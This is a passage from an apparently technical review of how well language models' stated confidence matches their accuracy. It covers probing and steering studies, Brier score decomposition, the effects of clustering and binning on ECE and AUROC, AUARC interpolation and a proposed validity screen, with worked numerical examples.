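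Miao and Ungar then combined the two directions. For each question, they used the probe to estimate the model's accuracy, then steered its stated confidence toward that estimate. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama's ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points and Qwen's from 36.0 to 10.7. Because the improvement relies on a probe trained on known results, it shows that researchers can extract an estimate of accuracy from the activations, but not that the model could have used this estimate itself. The probe may also respond partly to how difficult a problem looks, which predicts accuracy well on a set that mixes easy and hard problems.

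One of their conclusions goes beyond the evidence. When the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy in the model's activations were opposed (cosine −0.63), whereas they were weakly aligned (+0.26) when the model only rated its confidence. The researchers call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt requested the confidence first, and they used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the prompt or from preparation for the task.

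### Components that push the number up

While Miao and Ungar looked for directions, *Wired for Overconfidence* looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence in wrong answers. The main tests used Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a question and then gave a confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured the preference for high numbers just before the model wrote one:

$$\text{mean score of } \{70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99\} \;-\; \text{mean score of } \{0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30\}$$

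A number's score is the value that the model converts into the probability of the number's first token. In a model that writes numbers digit by digit, 90 and 99 have the same score because both start with 9, so the score reflects how high the stated confidence is but not whether it is a round number.

The researchers then replaced wrong answers with right ones, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. They selected the cases where this sharply reduced the preference for high numbers and traced which components had caused the fall. In the Qwen model, most of these components were in layers 24 to 35, near the end of its 36 layers, and eight of the ten most important were the same for all three sets of questions. On two of those sets, removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, eliminated 74 to 79 percent of the preference in both models.

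Steering the ten most important components away from high confidence lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on all questions, including those the model had answered correctly. PopQA and NQOpen contain open factual questions. The table gives the ECE before steering and at the best strength tested.

| Model | PopQA | NQOpen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.49 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.10 | 0.28 → 0.19 |
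| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 → 0.02 | 0.51 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 → 0.07 | 0.63 → 0.11 | not tested |

These effects are large for a change to so few components, and they are good evidence that the components help raise the number. They are weaker evidence that the altered models give lower numbers to wrong answers than to right ones, because lowering every number improves the ECE of an overconfident model, and the paper reports no AUROC. A simple formula applied afterwards to Llama's stated numbers did even better on PopQA, with an ECE of 0.008 on the half of the questions used for testing.

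Raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.063 to 0.020, but raised its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and result, from 0.146 to 0.161. Lower is better on both measures, so the stronger steering probably brought average confidence closer to accuracy while making the stated numbers less informative about individual answers.

On some questions, replacing Qwen2.5 3B's original answer with the right one had lowered the model's preference for high numbers. For those questions, the researchers also tried a plausible wrong answer of the same kind, such as one occupation for another, and an unrelated phrase of similar length. The preference fell by 8.50 with the right answer, 7.71 with the wrong answer and 8.68 with the unrelated phrase. In these cases, the components responded to the loss of the original answer and hardly at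 all to whether the new one was correct.

In another group of cases, however, putting in the right answer raised the preference for high numbers, so even a model with 3 billion parameters sometimes becomes more confident when it sees the right answer. The two groups shared none of their ten most important components.

### Confidence as commitment

These results fit a broader proposal that stated confidence measures how committed a model is to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tests this idea in eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and the reasoning model Kimi K2 Think. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw the answer again and had to either show it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know".

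Kumaran, who ran the experiment, compared how well the confidence predicted this decision with how well it predicted correctness:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The difference averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. It was close to zero for confidence calculated from token probabilities.

A positive difference does not establish the proposal, because it could also arise if stated confidence were only a poor estimate of correctness. For example, if a model withholds every answer to which it gives less than 60 percent, its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it withholds, however poorly it estimates correctness. Kumaran therefore removed from the stated confidence everything that the token probabilities could predict. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted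 whether the model withheld its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would have predicted neither.

Part of stated confidence is therefore related to the model's later decision but not to whether the answer is correct. This part can be interpreted as commitment. But the same model judges the same answer in writing in both measurements, so a general tendency to approve certain kinds of answer could also link them. In Gemma 4 31B, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers, which suggests that stated confidence and withholding share a cause inside the model.

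Stated confidence also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters stated percentages on MMLU that averaged 18 points higher when an answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Among these six, the difference ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 in Qwen3 30B. It was 11.2 points in GPT-5.2. On open questions, the average difference was between 8 and 16.5 points, depending on the question set.

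The MMLU test covered all four options of each question, so the model had not chosen most of these answers. The effect came from the label "own answer", not from an earlier choice. The wording may have contributed, since one prompt referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer". The experiment complements the replacement test in *Wired for Overconfidence*, which kept the answer in the model's own reply and changed only its content. Both the position and the content of an answer can raise confidence without making the answer more likely to be right.

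Seo, Lim and Kim reached a related conclusion in *ADVICE* (2026). According to Miao and Ungar's summary, models become overconfident because their stated confidence depends too little on the answer, and further training can correct this. In the experiments on Gemma 3 27B, however, overwriting the answer reduced confidence to the lowest class, which limits how far this claim can go. A model's confidence can depend strongly on which answer it gave but only weakly on whether that answer is right.

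### Asking for a confidence without an answer

If committing to an answer inflates a model's stated confidence, that confidence should be lower before the model answers. Xu, Wen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025). They showed each model ten questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly, without letting it answer. They collected the answers in a separate request.

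The comparison needs care because models give a percentage with every answer in the usual method and a count out of ten in the new one. But Xu and colleagues also had the models answer ten questions and then estimate how many they had got right. The table gives the average ECE, in percentage points, over nine sets of science questions from MMLU and the harder GPQA. These averages are calculated from the nine individual results because the paper's table swaps the averages for Claude and GPT-4o.

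| Model | Percentage with each answer | Count after answering | Count without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

For GPT-4o, replacing percentages with a count and leaving out the answers each produced about half of the improvement. For the other two models, leaving out the answers produced nearly all of it. The method cut GPT-4o's average ECE by about 43 percent. The paper reports 58.4 percent because of the same mix-up.

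On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o's mean confidence was 87 percent when it gave a percentage with each answer, but only 31 percent of its answers were right. When it estimated its score without answering, it predicted 25 percent, and its actual score was 36 percent. On 100 easier questions from NQOpen, its estimate was 75 percent and its score was 74 percent. GPT-4o evidently had some information about which kind of question it tends to get wrong that its usual confidence ratings did not convey.

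Because the method gives one estimate for ten questions, it cannot show a user which of the ten answers to check. It also made some models underconfident on easy questions. Llama 3 70B got 90 percent of the college biology questions right with either method, but its ECE on them rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points. Llama's and Claude's estimates changed little with the difficulty of the questions, so much of their improvement came from stating lower numbers.

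### Missing information or a poor report?

When a model states high confidence in a wrong answer, it may contain no sign that the answer is doubtful, or it may contain a sign that does not affect the stated number. There is good evidence that the second explains why the numbers are so high. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27. Replacing each value with the accuracy observed at that value on a separate set of questions reduced the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. The stated values therefore carried usable information about average accuracy, but the model expressed it with the wrong percentages.

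Such a conversion cannot separate answers with the same stated confidence or correct the ranking of the rest. In the same experiments, stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones less well than confidence calculated from token probabilities. Kumaran's later tests found the same in all four models tested without written reasoning. One was GPT-4o, whose size is not public, and the other three had 27 to 235 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated numbers. The models' token probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that their stated numbers left out.

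Gemma 4 31B was an extreme case on MMLU-Pro, with more than 98 percent of its stated confidence numbers at 100. When the same model chose among ten confidence classes described in words, its choices still predicted which answers it would later withhold, so its confidence differed between answers in ways that the numbers did not show.

A model's repeated answers to the same question can reveal information that its stated confidence leaves out. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared stated confidence with the agreement between repeated answers. Both had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04, but agreement had more than twice the resolution, a measure of how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence. The comparison used partly different questions for each measure, so the size of the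 advantage is uncertain.

For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Miao and Ungar's accuracy probes also suggest that stated confidence omits some of the information the model has about its accuracy. A training experiment with Llama 3 8B in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests the same. Training lowered the model's mean stated confidence from 86.9 percent, about 52 points above its accuracy, to 40.3 percent, less than 5 points above. It mainly changed how the late layers turned activations into a number, and it moved wrong answers towards low confidence rather than lowering confidence equally on all answers. These changes would be expected if the model already had the information, although training on labelled answers could also have added some.

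Other evidence suggests that better reporting would not be enough. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted whether the model would later stand by that answer, with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66, roughly the same as the stated number, the worded class and the token probabilities combined. A linear probe at one token can miss information stored elsewhere or in a more complex form. But if 0.66 is close to the limit, even a perfect report of what the model had computed by then would still rank many wrong answers above right ones.

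Stated confidence may compare differently with token probabilities in models that reason in writing. In Kumaran's tests, these models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Doing better than token probabilities doesn't show that the stated number conveys everything the model has computed, because the probability of a final answer reflects little of the doubt that arose earlier in the reasoning.

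There is less evidence for models with 3 billion parameters. *Wired for Overconfidence* locates much of what pushes the number up in these models, but it does not measure how much their activations reveal about whether their answers are correct. The researchers in these studies examined activations only in models with up to 31 billion parameters. For GPT-4o and other commercial models, the evidence that information gets lost comes entirely from their outputs.

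## What clustered values hide from calibration scores and from users

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its stated confidence doesn't help users find the wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues recorded an extreme case when they asked GPT-4 to reason step by step on the math word problems in GSM8K. The model stated 100 percent confidence every time and got 93.6 percent of the problems right. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, so the ECE was only 0.064. But every right answer tied with every wrong one in confidence, so the AUROC was 0.5.

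GPT-4's ECE on the same set was almost five times as high with a prompt that did not ask for reasoning as with the step-by-step prompt, but its AUROC was 0.81. The step-by-step prompt improved accuracy and ECE but was much worse for finding errors.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and result, responds to both calibration and discrimination:

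$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here p_i is the stated confidence in answer i, written as a fraction, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always states 50 percent scores 0.25.

To separate calibration from discrimination, take all the answers with the same stated confidence p_k. If a share a_k of them is right, their average squared difference is

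$$a_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-a_k)\,p_k^2 = (p_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap at that value. The second depends only on how mixed the results are among answers with the same number. Averaging over all the values and rearranging the second term gives

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

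where n_k is the number of answers with value k and ā is the overall accuracy. Murphy introduced this three-part split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the stated values, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, not on the stated confidence values.

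GPT-4's Brier score on GSM8K was 0.064, with 0.004 from reliability and 0.060 from uncertainty. Resolution was zero because GPT-4 stated the same confidence for every answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure resolution, so it could not show that GPT-4's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Nine answers in ten at 95 percent

Most models use more than one value, but often one of them dominates. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions with these results:

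| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 900 | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| 80 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The model is overconfident by 15 points at 95% and by 30 points at 80%, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.165. Pairing each of the 770 right answers with each of the 230 wrong ones gives 177,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher stated confidence in 36,000 pairs and the wrong answer does in 9,000. The other 132,100, about three quarters, are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (36,000 + 66,050) / 177,100, or about 0.576.

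The parts of the Brier score are:

- Reliability: 0.9 × 0.15² + 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.0293
- Resolution: 0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.27² = 0.0081
- Uncertainty: 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.1771

The score is 0.0293 (reliability) − 0.0081 (resolution) + 0.1771 (uncertainty) = 0.198. Resolution would equal uncertainty if every stated confidence were either 0 or 100 percent and always correct. Here resolution is less than 5 percent of uncertainty.

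A developer who knows the accuracy at each value can repair the calibration by replacing 95 with 80 and 80 with 50. This makes the ECE and the reliability term zero. The AUROC stays at 0.576 and the resolution at 0.0081, because the new numbers divide the answers into the same two groups in the same order. The weather-forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

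*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* expresses reliability and resolution as differences between Brier scores. Reliability is the score of the original confidence values minus that of the corrected values, in this example 0.198 − 0.169 = 0.029. Resolution is the score of a constant 77 percent, the overall accuracy, minus that of the corrected values, or 0.177 − 0.169 = 0.008. The model's original values score worse than the constant, although the constant cannot rank answers.

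The correction also has limited value for a user who wants a group of answers with few errors. The user can either keep all the answers, of which 23 percent are wrong, or keep only those with the higher number, of which 20 percent are wrong. No cutoff brings the error rate below 20 percent, even though the corrected numbers are perfectly calibrated.

The 900 answers may still differ greatly in how likely they are to be right. Suppose 600 of them are on familiar subjects, where the model is right 90 percent of the time, and 300 are on unfamiliar ones, where it is right 60 percent of the time. That makes 540 + 180 = 720 right answers, as before. The table compares the model's stated confidence with three alternatives for the same answers.

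| Numbers given to the 1,000 answers | ECE | AUROC | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 and 80, as stated | 0.165 | 0.576 | 0.0081 | 0.198 |
| 80 and 50, corrected | 0 | 0.576 | 0.0081 | 0.169 |
| 77 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.177 |
| 90, 60 and 50 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.0261 | 0.151 |

The last three rows have the same ECE, but the last has more than three times the resolution of the second. It also gives users a group of 600 answers, only 10 percent of which are wrong.

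The difference can cost users money. Suppose checking an answer costs $1 and an unnoticed error costs $6, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above one in six. With the corrected values of 80% and 50%, both groups have error rates above that limit, so the cheapest policy is to check all 1,000 answers for $1,000. With values of 90%, 60% and 50%, the user can check 400 answers and accept the other 600, which contain 60 errors, for a total of $400 + $360 = $760.

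### Why rounding costs little and crowding costs much

Rounding also puts unlike answers together, but the differences between them are small. If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model states c + e, its expected squared difference is

$$c(1-c) + e^2$$

An error of e in the stated confidence therefore adds e² to the Brier score. Rounding to steps of width h produces errors between −h/2 and h/2. When these are evenly spread, their average square is h²/12. For steps of five points, that is

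$$\frac{0.05^2}{12} \approx 0.0002$$

A well-calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly over the whole scale has a Brier score of 1/6, or about 0.1667. Rounding its confidence to multiples of five percent raises that score to about 0.1669. Its AUROC falls from 0.833 by less than 0.001, because almost all the new ties are between answers with nearly equal chances of being correct.

If a model's chances of being right range evenly from 50 to 100 percent and it states the same confidence for every answer, the best number to state is 75. The mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the true chance is then 0.5²/12, or about 0.02. That is a hundred times the figure for a five-point step, because the range is ten times as wide and the differences are squared. Stating 95 instead of 75 adds another 0.04, which a simple correction can remove.

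The Brier score understates one problem with rounding. When confidence is rounded to the nearest five points, 100 percent covers every chance of being correct from 97.5 percent upwards, so an answer with a 2 percent risk of error gets the same number as one with a 0.1 percent risk. The Brier score hardly differs between the two, but a hospital or a bank might need to tell them apart. A logarithmic score is much stricter because its penalty for an error at 100 percent is infinite.

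### Rounding in a forecasting tournament

Evidence from human forecasters supports the distinction between rounding and crowding. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The participants estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. The researchers replaced each estimate with the midpoint of a wider range and calculated how much worse the Brier score became on each of 380 questions.

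The ranges correspond to common ways of speaking. Seven ranges match a list of phrases such as "very unlikely" and "even chance", three match low, moderate and high confidence, and two match a statement that something is likely or unlikely. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score for ranges of equal width. "Superforecasters" are the top 2 percent of performers in each year.

| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
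|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

For all forecasters together, the average loss from using seven ranges was 1.9 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Each range is about 14 points wide, nearly three times the width of a five-point step. The formula for evenly spread forecasts predicts an increase of 0.0017, or about 1 percent of 0.153, close to the actual loss. With two ranges, it predicts about 14 percent, less than half the actual average. Much of the difference probably comes from forecasts near 0 and 100, which move furthest when they are replaced by the midpoint of a wide range.

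The superforecasters' percentage increases look so large partly because their scores were already very low. If someone gives an event a 2 percent chance and it does not happen, the score is 0.0004. Moving that forecast to 25 percent, the midpoint of the lower half of the scale, raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as high. The superforecasters' median increases were smaller, at 10, 55 and 142 percent, but still far above those for the other groups.

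Most of the original forecasts were round numbers. Friedman and colleagues report that 49 percent were multiples of ten and another 25 percent were other multiples of five. Grouping the forecasts into coarser ranges still lost some detail. Only 19 percent of the estimates were exactly 0 or 100 percent.

A model that states 95 or more on nine answers out of ten has much less detail to lose through rounding. The comparison is not exact, because a model rates an answer it chose itself. But both prefer multiples of five, and that preference loses little information. The more serious problem in the models is that so many answers share one or two of those multiples.

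The tournament also suggests that coarse numbers lose more accuracy when the forecaster knows more. Untrained people lost the least because their finer distinctions were the least informative. Similarly, a clustered scale discards more useful information the better a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. There is evidence that some models have such unused information, since token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated numbers did in some tests.

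### How the choice of bins changes the ECE

Clustering also makes the ECE less reliable, because the result can change with the choice of bins. Dai and Wang calculated the ECE of two models on MMLU with 10, 15 and 20 bins of equal width, and with 10 bins that each held about the same number of answers.

| Model | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins | 10 bins with equal numbers of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
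| GPT-5.2 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.078 |

The answers and stated confidence are the same in each row. For GPT-5.2, the highest figure is twice the lowest. The paper's text gives the difference between 10 and 20 bins as up to about 13 percent, but its figures give 24 percent for GPT-5.2 and 26 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. The paper has other errors, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the effect is easy to reproduce by hand.

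Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence on 500 answers, of which 475 are right (95 percent), and 95 percent confidence on another 500, of which 450 are right (90 percent). It is underconfident by five points at 90 and overconfident by five points at 95. If a single bin covers 90 to 100, mean confidence and accuracy are both 92.5 percent, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If the two values fall into separate bins, the ECE is 0.05.

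Even with a fixed number of bins, the ECE can depend on how software handles values on the edge between two bins. With ten bins of equal width, 90 is one of these values. Some software puts an edge value in the upper bin, which gives an ECE of zero in this example, and some puts it in the lower bin, which gives 0.05. Round numbers often fall on bin edges, so this choice can affect a large share of a model's answers.

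The choice of bins affects the ECE only when a bin mixes overconfident and underconfident values, because only errors of opposite sign cancel out. In the example with 900 answers at 95 and 100 at 80, both values are overconfident, so the ECE is 0.165 however the scale is divided, even with a single bin. Splitting a bin either leaves the ECE unchanged or raises it by undoing some cancellation, which fits the higher ECE with 20 bins than with 10 in both models that Dai and Wang tested.

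Bins with equal numbers of answers can separate answers that have the same stated confidence. GPT-5.2 stated 95 on 40.8 percent of the MMLU questions, so that value would fill about four of the ten bins. The stated confidence gives no basis for deciding which of those answers goes in which bin.

On a scale from 0 to 20, the two binning methods gave ECEs within 0.01 of each other for both models, and ECE was lower than on the usual scale with 10, 15 or 20 bins. A comparison between scales can therefore hold even when the individual ECEs change with the bins. But comparing one paper's ECE of 0.08 with another's 0.10 is informative only if both used the same bins.

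Clustered values can each have their own bin, since there are often only 10 to 30 of them, and researchers then don't have to choose bin edges. This works poorly for rare values, because if a model states 73 percent only once, the accuracy at that value has to be 0 or 100 percent, and the calibration gap will be large however well calibrated the model is. The same chance variation makes resolution look higher than it is. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* warns that the usual method gives biased estimates of the parts of the Brier score. Researchers can limit the problem by merging rare values with their neighbours and reporting which ones they merged.

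### Curves with too few points

A related problem affects scores for selective answering, where a system keeps only the answers in which it is most confident. An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as the system rejects more of its least confident answers. The area under this curve (AUARC) summarizes it in one number, and higher is better.

When a model states few distinct confidence values, the curve has few real points. Merdjanovska and colleagues give an example from the film-review test, where rejecting 23.6 percent of Qwen3-32B's answers left the rest 97.9 percent accurate. The next possible cutoff rejected 39.7 percent and left the rest 98.7 percent accurate. A developer who wanted 98 percent accuracy had to reject about 140 more of the 872 answers, only about seven of them wrong, because all 140 had the same stated confidence.

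To calculate the area, researchers have to decide what accuracy to assume between the points. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, as if accuracy rose gradually. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy flat until the next cutoff the system can use. By convention, the curve ends at 100 percent accuracy when the system has rejected everything, so a straight line to that last point can add a large area.

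In the example with 1,000 answers, the curve starts at an accuracy of 0.77, rises to 0.80 once the system has rejected the 100 answers at 80, and ends at 1. The two methods give

$$\text{linear: } 0.1 \times \tfrac{0.77+0.80}{2} + 0.9 \times \tfrac{0.80+1}{2} = 0.889$$

$$\text{stepwise: } 0.1 \times 0.77 + 0.9 \times 0.80 = 0.797$$

The system cannot keep picking out errors among the 900 answers at 95, because they all have the same number, but the linear figure assumes that it can. Rejecting some of them at random would leave the expected accuracy of the rest at 80 percent. GPT-4's constant 100 on GSM8K is the clearest example of this flaw. Those confidence values allow no selection at all, yet linear interpolation would give an area of 0.968. Stepwise interpolation would give 0.936, which is the model's accuracy.

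Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this choice can reverse a ranking of methods. They compared five ways of measuring Qwen3-32B's confidence and averaged the results over four classification tasks.

| Measure of confidence | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
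| Mean stated confidence over four answers | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.723 | 0.723 |

In the first measure, consistency sampling, the model answers the same question four times, and the share of replies that agree is used as its confidence. This share can take no more than four values. Consistency sampling ranked first with linear interpolation but last with stepwise interpolation, not far above the 0.652 that random confidence values scored. Ordinary stated confidence scored higher than token probability with linear interpolation and lower with stepwise interpolation. Token probabilities have so many distinct values that the choice of interpolation made no difference to their score.

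For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistency sampling fell from first (0.814) to last (0.703) among the four available measures. Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected the public code of several earlier papers and found that it used linear interpolation. Published comparisons may therefore rank clustered measures too high.

### Cacioli's validity screen

Cacioli argues that researchers should check whether heavily clustered values carry any information before calculating calibration scores for them. He modelled his test for this, the validity screen, on how psychologists check responses to personality questionnaires. They first look for people who gave the same answer to every question, and they do not interpret those people's other scores.

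The screen divides stated confidence into high and low at a chosen cutoff and then calculates three quantities:

- L is the share of wrong answers with high confidence. A value of 0.95 or more suggests that the model is confident whatever it answers.
- Fp is the share of right answers with low confidence. A value of 0.50 or more means that the model withholds confidence from most of its right answers.
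- RBS is Fp − (1 − L), the share of low confidence among right answers minus the share among wrong ones. A positive value means that confidence points in the wrong direction.

In the trivia test of seven small models, Cacioli put the cutoff at 50. He also counted a model's confidence as invalid if more than 95 percent of its values were on one side of it. All seven models failed. He concluded that clustering at the top is a failure of validity, not of calibration, since "no post-hoc rescaling can recover what was never emitted."

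The label "invalid" is too strong if it means that the numbers carry no information. The AUROC of the seven models ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so their confidence carried some information about which answers were right. Averaged over the seven models, stated confidence also followed the difficulty of the questions, with a correlation of 0.50. The point about rescaling is correct, and is the same as the rule that correction cannot improve resolution.

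Cacioli replies that the AUROC depends on the 3 to 13 percent of answers below the ceiling, and that a system cannot act on a signal that is the same for 97 percent of its inputs. This explanation is incomplete. If a model is right on 70 percent of the questions and only 3 percent of its answers are below 95, its AUROC could not exceed 0.55 if all the higher values were tied. His ceiling combines every value from 95 to 100, but the AUROC can count a 95 as lower than a 100, so some of the information may lie inside the cluster.

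A system can also make some use of a few low values. In the example with 1,000 answers, where the AUROC is 0.576, checking the 100 answers at 80 would find 50 errors, while checking 100 answers at random would find about 23. The other 180 errors are all at 95, where stated confidence can't distinguish them from correct answers. Whether the signal is good enough depends on how serious those remaining errors are.

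The evidence that the screen predicts usefulness has also weakened. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) required models to keep or withdraw each answer and let them bet on it. The average AUROC was 0.624 for the 14 models that passed the screen and 0.357 for the three that failed. The trivia paper cites these figures in support of the screen.

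The average of 0.357 was low mainly because DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.031, while the other two models scored 0.522 and 0.518. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), which was corrected in November, reports that Cacioli's software had recorded 71 of DeepSeek-R1's refusals to answer as confident errors. Cacioli also notes that the comparison used the same questions for the screen and the AUROC, and he now treats it as a description rather than a validation. The models that passed had AUROCs between 0.539 and 0.717, which largely overlaps with the range for the seven small models that failed the trivia test, although the questions and the form of the confidence were different.

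In the corrected paper, a large share of answers on one side of the cutoff now leads only to a warning, because any model that is nearly always right will have many high values. To pass the screen, a model must also give low confidence measurably more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Cacioli now says that the verdict applies only to the chosen cutoff. Most of the models he tested on MMLU and other question sets failed with the cutoff at 50, because almost all their values were above it, but most passed with the cutoff at 90 or 95.

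In the example with 1,000 answers, the cutoff also determines whether the same stated values count as valid. With a cutoff of 50, every answer counts as highly confident, so L is 1 and the confidence is invalid. With a cutoff of 95, L is 180/230, or 0.78, and Fp is 50/770, or 0.06. RBS is then −0.15, clearly below zero, so the confidence is valid. After the answers are split into high and low confidence, the AUROC is (1 − RBS)/2, which is 0.5 with the first cutoff and 0.576 with the second.

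Whether a model passes can depend entirely on how answers tied at the cutoff are counted. Cacioli set the cutoff at each model's median confidence. Of 33 models tested on MMLU, 31 passed when answers exactly at the median counted as high confidence, and 28 failed when they counted as low. He therefore recommends using the cutoff that a system will apply in practice, and measuring ranking with the AUROC of the original values.

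Clustering is better explained by allowing for problems with both validity and calibration than by choosing strictly between them. The seven small models had both. A correction could lower their stated confidence to match their accuracy, but it could not separate answers that shared a number. To separate those answers, a researcher needs other information from the model, such as the token probabilities behind the number.

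### What to report

A study of stated confidence should include a table of every confidence value the model used, with the number of answers and the accuracy at each one. Readers can use the table to calculate the ECE with any bins, the Brier score and its components, the AUROC and the effect of any cutoff, but they cannot reconstruct the table from those scores. Dai and Wang likewise recommend looking at the distribution before interpreting a calibration score.

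Three further figures show the clustering: the number of distinct confidence values, the share of answers at the most common value, and the share of ties, which are pairs of one right and one wrong answer given the same confidence. In the example these are 2, 90 percent and 75 percent. With 75 percent ties, an AUROC of 0.576 means the model ranks only a quarter of the pairs but gets four out of five of those right, whereas with no ties it would mean the model ranks every pair and is often wrong.

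The report should also include some details of the method. Cacioli's proposed reporting table lists the exact model, how the researchers asked for confidence, the original scale, the cutoff and the number of answers excluded. For rejection-based curves, readers also need to know the interpolation method.

The accuracy at each confidence value needs a margin of error. In the example, the 80 percent accuracy at 95 comes from 900 answers and is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, while the 50 percent accuracy at 80 comes from 100 answers and is uncertain by about 10. A model that is good at the task also makes few errors to study. Cacioli calculates that it takes at least 35 errors to establish that a model is confident regardless of whether it is right, and 139 if the model lowers its confidence on one error in 20. A model that is right 95 percent of the time would have to answer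 about 700 questions to make 35 errors, and nearly 2,800 to make 139.

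## Attempts to restore finer and lower values

Methods for getting more informative confidence values out of a model also help show where the information is lost. If the model's token probabilities still distinguish a doubtful answer from a safe one, and the difference is lost only when the model picks a number, then reading those probabilities should recover it. If the difference is lost earlier, researchers have to ask the model further questions or train it.

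### Reading the probabilities behind the number

The cheapest method replaces the written number with an average of the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues calculate this token-weighted confidence digit by digit:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{first digit} = d) \;+\; \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{second digit} = d)$$

Weighting each digit by its probability breaks ties because two answers that both get a 95 rarely have the same digit probabilities. In the earlier example, 70 had a probability of 0.40, 95 had 0.35 and 90 had 0.25, and the model wrote 95. The first digit is 9 with a probability of 0.60 and 7 with 0.40, so the weighted average of 90 and 70 is 82. After a 9, the second digit is 5 with a probability of 0.58 and otherwise 0, which adds 2.9. The result is 84.9, close to the exact average of 83.75. The small error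 arises because the second digit's probabilities depend on the first, and commercial interfaces usually return them only for the first digit the model wrote. The formula also covers only two-digit numbers, so a reply of 100 needs separate treatment.

The table shows the averages for Qwen3-32B on the four classification tasks. The cost is relative to asking for a label without any confidence.

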